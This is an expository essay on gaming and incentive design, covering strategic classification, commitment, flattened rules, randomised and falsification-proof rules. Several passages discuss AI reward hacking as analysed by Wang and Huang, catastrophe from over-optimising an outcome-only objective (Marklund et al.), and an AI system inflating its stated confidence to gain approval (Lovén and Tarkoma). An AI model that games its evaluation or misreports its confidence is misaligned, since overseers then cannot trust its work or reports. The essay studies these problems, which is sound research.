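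Miller and colleagues class a rule as encouraging improvement if it raises true quality on average, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. This test leaves out followers' costs, which a leader also needs to calculate the lost surplus. In the worked case at κ = 1, the naive leader's bonus counts as encouraging improvement because it raises the value from 0 to 1, even though gaming uses up the whole surplus.

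Their main theorem shows that designing good incentives is at least as hard as working out what causes what. Suppose a procedure could take data on any set of quantities, together with the followers' costs, and either find a rule that brings improvement or report that none exists. We could use it to find out whether contributions cause skill or skill causes contributions. We would set the costs so that people could change only their contributions, then ask for a rule that improves skill. Contributions cause skill if the procedure finds such a rule, and skill causes contributions if it reports that none exists. Repeating this for every linked pair of quantities would give us the direction of every link. Since data from passive observation can't generally settle these directions, no such procedure can work from that data alone.

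The theorem assumes that wherever one quantity causes another, some change to the cause would raise the average of the effect. Miller and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of models, but they also describe an exception, in which a cause helps some people and harms others equally, so changing it leaves the average the same.

A leader can try to solve the problem by experimenting or by drawing on what it already knows about causes. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), some later researchers assume part of the causal structure, while others learn it by varying the rule and observing how people respond. A third group uses the published rules as what economists call instruments. A rule changes people's behaviour without otherwise affecting the outcome, so an analyst can use it to isolate the effect of the behaviour.

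A leader who scored only things that cause the value, hoping to avoid the gap, would rule out some useful measures. A test mark doesn't cause a child to know arithmetic, yet rewarding marks will improve arithmetic if the easiest way to raise them is to learn. Miller and colleagues give an algebraic example in which the rule rewards only a by-product of quality. Quality still improves, because changing the by-product and a cause of quality together takes followers less effort than changing the by-product alone.

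Baker's condition is hard to check for the same reason. The ministry has to know how much one more hour of lessons would add to marks and to learning, and it may not be able to work out these causal effects from its records of past marks and past learning.

### Is the gap inevitable?

Some recent papers on artificial intelligence treat the gap as unavoidable. Developers often train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting the system to score higher. The developer is the leader and the system is the follower. Researchers call it reward hacking when the system scores well without doing what the developer wanted.

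Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim to prove that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their main result rests on four assumptions that they think no alignment researcher should deny:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are.
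3. The system responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a limited budget of effort.

In Wang and Huang's model, the system divides its budget among the dimensions. It weights each dimension by a mix of what the evaluation rewards and what the developer wants, since training may have given it some of the developer's preferences. The evaluation's share of the mix is λ, a parameter between 0 and 1, so a dimension that the evaluation misses gets only 1 − λ times its true weight. Wang and Huang conclude that the system will put too little effort into the missed dimensions and that the developer will get less than the first best. They present this as an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's result.

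The conclusion doesn't follow from the four assumptions alone. In the model, the developer wants to maximise a weighted sum of all the dimensions, which is a single number. An evaluation that reported this number would satisfy the second assumption, because it would have one dimension instead of many, and a system that maximised it would do what the developer wanted. In terms of the angle formula, the score only has to point in the same direction as the developer's weights.

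Wang and Huang's result also depends on giving each evaluated dimension its own reward and the others none. They object to a single overall score because it would let the system improve along only one direction, but one direction is enough if it is the right one. Such a score may well be impossible to build for complicated work, which would be a good reason to expect reward hacking. But that is a claim about what developers can measure, and the four assumptions don't include it.

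Even with the further step, the loss can be zero. Suppose the developer cares three times as much about accuracy as about elegance, and the evaluation covers only accuracy. The system has one unit of effort, and e units of effort on either dimension produce ln(1 + e) units of quality. If all the effort goes into accuracy, the last bit is worth 1.5 per unit to the developer, while the first bit on elegance would be worth only 1. The best plan is therefore to put everything into accuracy, which the system does anyway. Wang and Huang claim a strict loss even in cases like this, but a step in their proof fails when the best plan puts no effort into one of the dimensions.

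A proof that some loss is inevitable does not establish its size, and the loss may be small. For example, suppose two dimensions are equally important, the evaluation covers only one of them and gives it the correct weight, and e units of effort produce 2√e units of quality. The developer then loses about 0.1 per cent of the first-best value if λ is 0.1, 5 per cent if it is 0.5, and 23 per cent if it is 0.9.

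A fifth assumption concerns systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Pairs of tools can interact, so Wang and Huang assume that the number of quality dimensions grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, then by counting, the fraction of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. They also claim that distortion must grow as coverage falls, but they haven't proved this. Many of the new dimensions might matter very little, and their earlier result compares the system with the first best only at a fixed level of coverage.

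The paper presents two other claims as conjectures. One is that above a certain level of capability, a system will start to spend effort on making its outputs harder to evaluate. The other is that from that point, greater capability may leave the developer worse off. The paper gives a partial argument for both, but a full proof would have to verify a condition that the paper doesn't check in general.

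Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, also call misspecification inevitable, but for practical reasons. They think that nobody can fully translate a developer's intentions into a formal objective, and that limited data and computing power prevent a trained system from satisfying even the objective it has. Both points seem right, and they imply some discrepancy. But a discrepancy can be harmless, and Maier and colleagues rely on other researchers' results about very strong optimisation to argue that this one is dangerous.

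### How powerful the follower is

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the case of an extremely capable follower. A designer gives an AI agent an objective that depends only on outcomes, such as curing cancer. The agent knows how the world works and picks the plan that scores best.

They compare the agent's performance with that of two baseline agents. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, so it will probably be useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second knows how the world works but pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's, and might rearrange the world in ways nobody would want. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines' performance levels.

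Their first theorem gives the least information about the designer's wishes that an objective must contain if a capable agent is to avoid catastrophe. In a simple version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the objective must contain at least

(1/p) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))] bits

Here q is the fraction of outcomes that are safe, t is the required chance of ending up with a safe one, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. If p is one in a million, the objective has to identify about a million safe outcomes so that the agent can probably reach one of them.

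Marklund and colleagues conclude that designers would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information, but whether the amount is prohibitive depends on the numbers. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, the required chance is a half and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Their far larger figure comes from their discussion of a hypothetical coding agent, not from the theorem itself. In that example, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

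It also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the values of the others, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about similar ones. The ministry's aim doesn't fit this assumption, because "more arithmetic is better" ranks a vast number of outcomes at once.

A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All the outcomes in a group are equally good, but the agent learns nothing about one group from another. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would barely reduce the information needed. Their argument supposes that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them, which they admit is an extreme case. If instead a group contained a million outcomes and the agent had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach each, it could reach at least one about 63 per cent of the time, and the multiplier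 1/p would fall from a million to less than two.

Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. However little information the designer can convey, some objective within that limit makes the agent more useful than the ignorant baseline, as long as the designer restricts how hard the agent optimises. The theorem also requires that some of the best uninformed plans might turn out better than others. Optimisation pressure has much the same effect here as the reward slope when gaming does damage. With no pressure, the designer gets the baseline. A little pressure can improve on it, and too much can be worse than none. The theorem shows that a suitable objective and level of pressure exist, but not how to find them.

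The catastrophe result also requires that the designer set the objective before the agent learns about the world and never revise it. Marklund and colleagues expect a designer who kept updating the objective to do better, because she could watch the agent act and correct it, and the agent could ask her about outcomes it was unsure of. They leave open under what conditions this would be enough to avert a catastrophe.

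## What commitment changes

Game theory mostly implies that a ministry is harder to exploit if it publishes its bonus and sticks to it than if it keeps its options open, even though every school then knows exactly what to game. The catastrophe result of Marklund and colleagues may suggest instead that commitment creates the gap between intended and gamed outcomes, because the result depends on a designer who never revises the objective.

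### The value of committing

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing only its own. It is the usual prediction when two players move at the same time. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that a leader who can commit to a random mix of actions never does worse than in any of these equilibria, because it can always commit to the strategy it would have played in its best one. The follower's reply in that equilibrium is still a best response, and by the usual convention the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

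Suppose a ministry decides whether to audit a school's test, and the school decides whether to teach its pupils or coach them in the answers. Each cell gives the ministry's payoff first and the school's second.

| | School teaches | School coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry audits | −1, 0 | −2, −3 |
| Ministry does not audit | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |

If both move at once, in the only equilibrium the ministry audits a quarter of the time and the school coaches a third of the time, and the ministry's average payoff is −4/3. If the ministry instead commits to auditing a quarter of the time, the school is indifferent between teaching and coaching. By assumption it then teaches, and the ministry's payoff rises to −1/4. The ministry audits as often as before, but it does better because the commitment keeps it auditing a school that teaches, which it would otherwise have no reason to do.

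The ministry does not have to rely on the assumption about ties. If the school coached when indifferent, the ministry's payoff would be −3.5, but the ministry can break the tie itself by auditing 26 per cent of the time. The school then strictly prefers to teach, and the ministry's payoff is −0.26. In an earlier version of their work, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) showed that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, which is a single number in all but special games.

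Being able to commit to a random mix matters more. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who has to announce a single move always loses to a sensible opponent, but if she can instead announce that she will choose each move with equal chance, she does as well as if both had moved at once.

The guarantee has other limits. Most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions fail with three or more players. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that a follower can misrepresent its payoffs to bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does.

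Partial commitment can be worse than none. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) studies leaders who can promise only to choose from some set of actions. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. The leading firm earns 0.40 if it can commit to an exact quantity and 0.12 if it can't commit at all. Suppose instead it has to promise either to produce between 1/8 and 1/3 of a unit or to stay out of that range. If it promised to stay out, its rival might expect it to produce only 1/8 and so produce a lot, which would make 1/8 the leader's best remaining choice. To avoid this, the leader may promise to stay in the range, and it then earns 0.08. This is one of two equilibria, and the other gives the leader 0.12. The paper also shows that if the options divide the leader's possible actions into unbroken intervals, the leader gets at least its lowest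 payoff without commitment.

### Estimating a hidden trait

Von Stengel and Zamir's result covers games in general, so it doesn't give the size of the benefit when the leader rewards a score. Frankel and Kartik worked this out for an estimation model. One application is a search engine meant to rank websites by relevance. The engine can't measure relevance directly, so it computes a score from each site's text and metadata, which the owner can improve through search engine optimisation.

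Each site has a relevance η (eta) and its owner has a gaming ability γ (gamma), which covers both skill at optimisation and willingness to do it. The engine announces a rule y = βx + β₀, where x is the site's score, y is how favourably the engine ranks it, β is the weight on the score and β₀ is a constant. The owner wants a high y, and raising the score above its natural level η costs (x − η)²/(2mγ), where m measures how easy the score is to manipulate for everyone. An extra unit of score earns the owner β and costs (x − η)/(mγ), so the owner stops at

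x = η + mβγ

The engine's loss is the average of (y − η)², which Frankel and Kartik split into two parts. *Information loss* is the error that would remain if the engine used the best linear estimate of relevance from the scores it receives. *Misallocation* is the extra error from ranking sites differently from that estimate.

Suppose that m = 1, that relevance and gaming ability both have a standard deviation of 1, and that they are uncorrelated. Once the engine has set β₀ to remove the average error, its loss is

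(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is large when the engine puts too little weight on the score and so ranks relevant and irrelevant sites too close together. The second comes from differences in gaming between owners. An owner's gaming adds βγ to the score, and the rule multiplies this by β again, so gaming adds β²γ to the ranking. Squaring that gives a factor of β⁴ in the average squared error.

A naive engine sets β = 1, since without gaming the score would equal relevance. A re-fitting engine repeatedly regresses relevance on the latest scores and uses the coefficient as its new weight. If the current weight is β, the regression gives 1/(1 + β²). Starting from 1, the weights go to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settle at 0.68. An anticipating engine chooses β = 0.59, which minimises the loss.

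| | Weight β | Information loss | Misallocation | Total loss | Weight a new regression would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Re-fitting | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| Anticipating | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 | 0.74 |

The naive engine predicts no loss, but it does no better than it would by ignoring the score and ranking every site the same. Both engines that allow for gaming predict their losses correctly.

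Commitment therefore neither creates the gap in this example nor does much to close it. Re-fitting had already removed 68 per cent of the naive engine's loss, and commitment cuts the remainder by 9 per cent. The loss leaves out what owners spend on gaming. That spending rises with the square of β, so the anticipating engine's lower weight of 0.59 also cuts it by about a quarter. The reduction in loss is still small if gaming ability varies far more. With a standard deviation of 10, the re-fitting engine loses 0.80 and the anticipating engine 0.77.

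The benefit can be much larger if the least relevant sites game the most. Suppose the correlation between relevance and gaming ability is close to −1 and the standard deviations are still 1, but m is just above 1/4. At a weight of 2, gaming roughly halves the differences between scores, and multiplying by 2 restores them, so the ranking is almost perfect. But a re-fitting engine's regression would give a slightly higher weight, which would bring more gaming and compress the scores further, until the weight settled close to 4. At that weight, gaming almost eliminates the differences between scores, and the engine does hardly better than if it ignored the scores. Frankel and Kartik use this extreme case to show that commitment can be worth almost as much as the entire first best.

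### Why a slightly flatter rule helps

Frankel and Kartik proved that the best committed weight is always below the re-fitted one, as long as the re-fitted weight is positive and the leader cares only about η. They call lowering the weight in this way "flattening" the rule.

At the fixed point, misallocation is zero because the engine already uses its scores as well as it can. Zero is the minimum, so the curve is flat there and a small change in the weight in either direction adds very little misallocation. Information loss, however, falls steadily as the weight is lowered from there, because owners game less and differences in their gaming ability distort the scores less.

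In the example with no correlation, cutting the weight by 0.01 from the fixed point lowers information loss by 0.0064 and raises misallocation by 0.0004. Cutting it by 0.02 doubles the reduction in information loss, to 0.0128, but roughly quadruples the increase in misallocation, to 0.0015. Economists call the reduction first-order and the increase second-order. Some cut therefore always helps, but misallocation rises faster than information loss falls as the cut grows, and in this example the best weight is 0.59.

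The argument depends on followers differing in their gaming ability. If γ were the same for everyone, the engine could correct every score exactly, as Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician does. No information would be lost, so a flatter rule would not help. Frankel and Kartik mention an exception. If many pupils reach a test's maximum mark, their marks no longer distinguish them, even if they're all equally good at gaming.

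### The temptation to use the data

The anticipating engine has committed to a weight of 0.59, but once the scores arrive, a regression on them would give 0.74. That weight would be right for those scores because owners have already gamed them in response to 0.59. Switching to 0.74 at that point would remove the misallocation and cut the loss from 0.289 to 0.258.

This works only if the owners don't expect it. If they expect the engine to revise its weight, they will game in response to the final weight they expect. The only weight the engine would not then revise is 0.68, where its loss is 0.318. An engine that always makes the best use of its data therefore ends up with worse data and less accurate rankings.

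Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the general form of this problem, which economists call time inconsistency. The best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once people have acted on it. In one of their examples, a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain says it will never build flood defences. But once houses are there, it will want to protect them, and people who foresee this will build. In another example, the promise of a patent encourages invention, but once an invention exists, everyone else would be better off if they could copy it freely.

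A leader who breaks its word in an incentive model usually does so to save money, as when the ministry withholds the promised bonus. The search engine's operator would break its word to make the rankings more accurate, which its staff may regard as doing their job.

Competition also makes the promise hard to keep. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underused credit records would lose out to rivals that used them fully, and the same applies to colleges and admissions tests. With many banks or colleges, they expect the market to settle at the fixed point, which would make their result an argument for government intervention, or even for collusion. They also discuss work by Ian Ball in which an intermediary combines several measures into a single score. The intermediary can't control how the decision-maker uses the score, but it can commit to a method of calculating it.

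### Limits of the advice to flatten

The advice is to make the rule flatter than the fixed point, but the resulting rule isn't always flatter than the naive rule. In the case with m just above 1/4, the best weight was about 2, twice the naive weight. Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised and their point as qualitative. Other economists have tried out a manipulation-proof rule on phone users in Kenya.

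The advice also depends on what the leader wants. A college may care about gaming ability as well as η because it thinks that the ability to prepare for a test predicts success in later courses. If gaming ability and η are uncorrelated and m = 1, the formula in Frankel and Kartik's paper implies that the leader should make the rule steeper than the fixed point once gaming ability accounts for more than about 38 per cent of what it wants to know. The result may also reverse if the leader values the effort that goes into the score, as a school might if preparing for the test involved real study. In the incentive model solved earlier, the leader rewarded the score only to encourage real work.

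Finally, the result compares only straight-line rules. Many decisions are all-or-nothing, and for these a leader has to choose a pass mark instead of a slope.

### Harsh and soft pass marks

Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, in *Testing under Information Manipulation*, modelled a manager who tests job applicants, such as airline pilots, and commits to a pass mark. The manager wants to hire only the fit applicants, but the unfit ones want the job too. In the simplest version, only unfit applicants can improve their marks, by learning to hide their weaknesses.

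One of their examples shows how this affects the pass mark. Marks run from 0 to 1. An unfit applicant's mark is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while a fit applicant's tends to be higher and falls below any given s with probability s². An unfit applicant can make an effort e, which lowers her payoff by e²/2 and gives her a chance e of drawing her mark from the fit applicants' distribution instead of her own. If the pass mark is s, drawing from that distribution would raise her chance of passing by s(1 − s), so she chooses e = s(1 − s).

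Her effort is highest when the pass mark is 1/2. If it's very low, she will probably pass anyway, and if it's very high, she will probably fail anyway. The manager can therefore discourage her by moving the pass mark further from 1/2 in either direction.

Suppose hiring an unfit applicant is as bad as rejecting a fit one. If there are half as many unfit applicants as fit ones, the manager should commit to a pass mark of 0.20, although he would prefer 0.23 once the marks are in. If there are one and a half times as many unfit applicants as fit ones, he should commit to 0.87, although he would later prefer 0.80. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun call the pass mark of 0.20 soft and the pass mark of 0.87 harsh.

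In both cases, the manager gives the test less influence than its results justify and leans towards what he would have done without it. This is similar to Frankel and Kartik's flatter rule, so their advice still partly applies to pass marks, but "flatter" can now mean either stricter or more lenient.

The advice reverses if the pass mark has more effect on fit applicants, whose effort makes the test more informative. The manager then generally wants to encourage effort, so when most applicants are fit he should set a stricter pass mark than he would later prefer, and when most are unfit, a more lenient one. To decide whether to be stricter or more lenient, he has to know whose behaviour the pass mark changes more, and he may not be able to tell from the marks alone.

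Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun suggest that soft standards may explain some American drug approvals. The Food and Drug Administration gives a "breakthrough" designation to drugs that look promising early on, and it has approved some of them even though later trials showed limited efficacy. This pattern fits their model, but pressure from patients or the regulator's attachment to its early judgement could also explain it.

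They also found that the manager can usually do better than with a pass mark alone. He can ask applicants whether they are fit, test only those who say yes, and give the others some chance of a job without a test. If he sets that chance correctly, unfit applicants have no reason to lie, and nobody wastes effort disguising themselves.

### When a steep rule works

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the advice to flatten. In their model, an agent reports how likely an action is to succeed, and a principal decides whether to approve it. Their main case is an AI system that states its confidence before asking for permission to act. The agent earns more for an accurate report, but it also values approval, so it has a reason to overstate the chance of success.

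In the worked example, an agent that believes the chance of success is p and reports r loses (r − p)² in reward for accuracy. Approval is worth 0.09 to the agent in the same units. The principal wants to approve actions with at least a 0.4 chance of success.

A naive principal would approve every report of 0.4 or more. An agent with a true chance of only 0.1 would then be willing to report 0.4, because the exaggeration lowers its expected score by 0.3² = 0.09, exactly what approval is worth to it. If the principal instead sets the bar at 0.7, an agent with a true chance of 0.4 is just willing to report 0.7, while anyone below 0.4 would lose more from exaggerating than approval is worth and so tells the truth. Agents between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, and the principal approves exactly those it would have approved if it knew their beliefs.

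The score gap remains, since reports overstate the truth by up to 0.3, but it leaves the principal no worse off. The agents give up some accuracy pay, which the benchmark leaves out. Anyone else who took a report of 0.7 at face value would be misled and couldn't correct for the overstatement, because agents with very different beliefs all send that report.

The rule needs to be steep, but it doesn't need a sudden jump at 0.7. The chance of approval could rise in a straight line from zero at a report of 0.55 to certainty at 0.70, a slope of about 6.7. If every part of the rule must be flatter than that, perfect sorting is impossible. Near this critical slope, the principal's loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in slope, so the loss is very small when the rule is slightly too flat, and doubling the shortfall multiplies the loss by about eight.

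The conflict with Frankel and Kartik is smaller than it looks, because Lovén and Tarkoma assume that every agent values approval equally, relative to accuracy pay. This is much like assuming that everyone has the same gaming ability, which also removes the information loss in Frankel and Kartik's model. If approval is instead worth 0.09 to some agents and 0.04 to others, no single bar sorts both groups correctly. A bar of 0.7 would be right for the first group but would wrongly turn away agents in the second with true chances between 0.4 and 0.5. A bar of 0.6 would be right for the second group but would let in agents from the first with true chances as low as 0.3.

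Their principal can also check each report against what happens. The search engine never observes a site's true relevance, so it can't penalize owners for exaggerating. Approval also can't be worth too much to the agent. In the example, if it were worth more than 0.36, an agent with a true chance just below 0.4 would be willing to claim certainty, and no bar would exclude that agent.

Under these conditions, the principal is also no longer tempted to revise the rule. It rejects agents who report less than 0.4 and approves those who report 0.7 or more, and no agent reports anything in between. The principal would make these same decisions if it chose after seeing the report.

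### Who really moves first

In all of these models, the party that writes the rule moves first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argued in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order instead depends on who adjusts faster. If a company changes its spam filter once every few months, spammers have time to find the best way past it, so the company leads. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to anticipate how the filter will react, so they lead, even though the company still writes the rule.

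Ride-hailing drivers, for example, sometimes log off together, wait for the company's algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back on.

Zrnic and colleagues proved that a company that adapts much more slowly than its users can learn to reach the outcome in which it leads, while one that adapts much faster reaches, on average, the outcome in which the users lead. They also found cases in which both sides prefer the users to lead. In one, a company predicts an outcome from a feature that users can freely shift by up to 2 units, and users want a high prediction. If the company leads, users take its weight on the feature as given and shift by the full 2 units. If the users lead, they know that a larger shift will make the company rely less on the feature, so they shift by only 1. With a true weight of 1, having the users lead reduces the company's avoidable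 loss from 0.40 to 0.25 and raises the users' gain from 0.40 to 0.50.

This is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir, who compared leading with moving at the same time, not with following, and let the leader commit to a random mix of moves. The company here has to deploy a single model, like a rock-paper-scissors player who announces "rock" in advance.

However, the example relies on an odd restriction. All users shift the feature by the same amount, but the company's formula has no constant term to subtract that shift. With one, the company could remove the shift's effect and would lose nothing, whoever led. Zrnic and colleagues' other main case is more convincing because a constant term can't correct for the users' changes. There the company sorts people into two classes, and only those who belong in the lower class alter their data. They proved that neither side does worse when the users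 lead. In simulations, both sides did better when users could make large changes and at most half belonged in the higher class. When users could make only small changes, or when nine in ten belonged in the higher class, the order made no difference.

Speed alone may not make the followers the leaders. Zrnic and colleagues treat the users as a group whose combined behaviour the company's model responds to. The drivers' trick works only because many of them log off together. A single website owner who refrained from gaming the rankings would barely change the search engine's next regression, and their site would rank lower.

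## Hiding, randomising or guarding the score

In the basic model, the follower knows exactly what the leader will reward, and gaming always costs κ times as much as real work. A leader may be able to change either condition, by keeping followers uncertain about the rule or by making the score harder to game.

### Keeping the follower guessing

Students who don't know which questions will be on an exam have to study the whole syllabus. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces this argument to Jeremy Bentham, who applied it to civil service exams in 1830.

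Some kinds of uncertainty don't help. If the ministry of education keeps the size of its bonus, b, secret, a school that doesn't mind risk acts on the average b it expects, and one that dislikes risk acts as if b were somewhat lower. Both still do 1/κ units of gaming for every unit of real work, and the ministry could have had the same result by announcing a smaller bonus.

Ederer and colleagues studied uncertainty about which task will count. In their model, the follower has two tasks, and only the follower knows which is easier. Suppose the ministry wants pupils to learn both arithmetic and reading. If a school puts x units of effort into its easier subject and y into its harder one, its cost is (x + 1.5y)²/2. Each unit is worth 2 to the ministry in the subject that gets more effort and 4 in the other. In the first best, the school puts 0.96 units into each subject, for a surplus of 2.88.

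If the ministry pays the same rate for both subjects, the school teaches only the easier one. The best such rate is 2, which gives a surplus of 2. Paying one and a half times as much for the harder subject would fix this, but the ministry doesn't know which subject the school finds harder. If it let schools choose between two schemes, each school would pick the one that pays more for the subject it finds easier. Ederer and colleagues proved that no menu of openly announced straight-line schemes can get both kinds of school to work on both subjects.

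Now suppose the ministry announces that it will toss a coin after the teaching is over, then pay 6 per unit for one subject and nothing for the other. A school that doesn't mind risk expects an average of 3 per unit in either subject, so it still teaches only the easier one. A school that dislikes risk worries that the coin will go against its stronger subject. Effort in the weaker subject pays off in exactly that case, when the school most needs the money. Its best response satisfies

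x + 1.5y = 2.4  and  x − y = ln(1.5)/(6r)

where r measures its dislike of risk. If r = 1, the school puts 1.00 units into the easier subject and 0.93 into the harder one.

The first equation doesn't contain r, so the uncertainty changes how the school divides its effort without reducing the cost-weighted total. The ministry does have to compensate the school for the risk. At r = 1 this compensation is only 0.02, because the school has nearly balanced its efforts and loses little whichever way the coin falls. The surplus is 2.83, close to the first best.

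If r is only 0.05, the school puts 1.77 units into the easier subject and 0.42 into the harder one, so its payment depends heavily on the coin toss. Although the school minds risk less, the risk still reduces the surplus by 0.41. The surplus is 1.93, slightly less than under the open scheme. The ministry could push the school towards balance by raising the stakes, for example by deducting money for marks in the losing subject. But if marks depend partly on luck, higher stakes also increase the loss of surplus from that luck.

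Ederer and colleagues found that an open scheme is better if the leader knows which task is easier, if the follower isn't averse enough to risk to work on both tasks, or if the leader doesn't care enough about balance. Randomising works best when the follower only slightly prefers one task, strongly dislikes risk, and has scores that depend little on luck. They add that the case for randomising is stronger when the leader can afford to measure only one task. Under an open rule, schools, for example, would then know which subject they could safely neglect. The leader must still be able to measure whichever task is chosen, so randomising doesn't help with kinds of teaching that no test covers.

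### Accepting people at random

Many leaders have to accept or reject people instead of paying them. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that such a leader can sometimes do better by accepting some applicants at random.

In one example, half the applicants are qualified and score 2, and half are unqualified and score 1. An unqualified applicant can fake a score of 2 by giving up something worth half as much as being accepted. If the leader accepts only those who score 2, every unqualified applicant fakes, so the leader accepts everyone and is right half the time. No other fixed rule does better. If the leader instead accepts everyone who scores 2 and a random half of those who score 1, faking raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by only 50 percentage points. That is worth no more than what the applicant would give up, so nobody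 fakes. The leader is then right about all the qualified applicants and half the unqualified ones, or 75 per cent of the total.

The leader needs randomness here because scores stop at 2. In another example, scores run from 1 to 100, applicants with at least 50 are qualified, and each point of faking uses up a third of the value of acceptance. The leader can then set the bar at 52, and no unqualified applicant gains by faking enough to reach it. The raised bar in Lovén and Tarkoma's example works the same way. Every decision is correct, but qualified applicants with 50 or 51 have to fake to be accepted.

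Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the costs qualified applicants incur by faking. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, some rule under which nobody fakes is at least as efficient as any other. The proof depends on giving the applicants' faking costs the same weight as accuracy, and the result can fail if the leader gives them less.

Their random rule also works only if the leader commits to it. Once applicants have reported honestly, the leader would like to reject everyone who scored 1, and if applicants expect this, they will all fake. Braverman and Garg proved that every random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule has this weakness.

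The ministry, by contrast, doesn't have to promise in advance that its coin will be fair. If schools expected arithmetic to win more often, they would put more effort into arithmetic, and the ministry could then save money by paying for reading. Ederer and colleagues showed that even odds are therefore the only equilibrium when the ministry chooses the odds at the same time as schools choose their efforts.

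### Rules that leave nothing to gain from faking

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, give a general condition for a rule that nobody has a reason to cheat. A leader hands out prizes, such as public housing or school places, and an applicant with a score of s wins one with probability α(s). Faking a score of t when the true score is s costs c(t|s), measured in prizes. Nobody gains from faking if, for every pair of scores,

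α(t) − α(s) ≤ c(t|s)

Faking must never raise the chance of a prize by more than it costs. Lowering the weight on the score helps meet this condition, but the leader then gives some prizes to the wrong people.

We can calculate that loss in a simple case. Suppose 100 applicants have true marks spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a place given to someone with a mark of s is worth s − 50 to the leader. For an applicant, the burden of faking each point equals a twentieth of the value of a place. The leader could set a bar at 50, set a bar at 70, or run a lottery in which the chance of a place rises steadily from zero at a mark of 40 to certainty at 60.

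| Rule | True marks of those who fake | Leader's gain | Applicants' gain, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar at 50 | 30 to 50 | 1,050 | 60 |
| Bar at 70 | 50 to 70 | 1,250 | 40 |
| Lottery from 40 to 60 | None | 1,233 | 50 |

The bar at 70 gives places to exactly the right people, because reaching it isn't worthwhile for anyone below 50. But applicants between 50 and 70 each use up, on average, half the value of a place on faking. The lottery is the best rule that meets the condition. Compared with the bar at 70, it reduces the leader's gain by 1.3 per cent and leaves the applicants 25 per cent better off.

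Perez-Richet and Skreta proved that, if faking has constant or increasing returns to scale, every applicant does at least as well under the best faking-proof rule as under the rule that allocates prizes best. In one of their illustrations, the faking-proof rule leaves the leader 6.25 per cent worse off and applicants 144 per cent better off, though this is the most favourable point in the range they plotted.

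A leader who cares only about who gets the prizes should therefore tolerate some faking, and arrange for deserving applicants to do it. The lottery looks better if the leader also cares about the applicants or about harm to others. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite the manipulation of Germany's liver transplant system, where the scandal reduced organ donation by 20 to 40 per cent. In the example, faking under the bar at 70 uses up the equivalent of 10 places. Before counting any harm from faking, the lottery leaves the leader about 17 worse off than that bar, so the lottery is better once each place's worth of faking does more than about 1.7 of harm. Some rule in between might be better still, and their theorem guarantees that the lottery is the best rule only when the harm reaches 20.

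Making a rule faking-proof loses much more surplus when the first small step of faking costs almost nothing, as it does if the cost of faking rises with the square of the amount. Any rule that rises with the score then rewards a little faking, so only a rule that ignores the score is faking-proof. In the basic incentive model, that rule pays no bonus and loses the whole first-best surplus, whereas the best slope at κ = 1 loses only half.

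If a headteacher's conscience adds a cost of c to each unit of gaming, as in the earlier example, any slope up to c prevents gaming. When c is less than 1, the best slope is the larger of c and κ/(κ + 1). With κ = 1 and c = 0.3, the best slope is 1/2, which allows some gaming but gives a surplus of 0.295, compared with 0.255 at a slope of 0.3, the highest that prevents gaming. With c = 0.6, the best slope is 0.6 and nobody games.

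### Are these rules unfair, and do followers learn them?

Braverman and Garg reject secrecy as a lasting solution, because information leaks and the public increasingly wants such rules to be transparent. They also concede that random acceptance may be illegal where applicants with identical records must get identical outcomes. The lottery between 40 and 60 would face the same objection.

They respond by proposing a noisier score with a fixed bar. An applicant who fakes can't control the noise, so a little faking raises her chance of passing only slightly, much as in a lottery. The leader still treats identical records identically. They also think it is easier to stop institutions from seeing some information than to stop them from using it once they have it.

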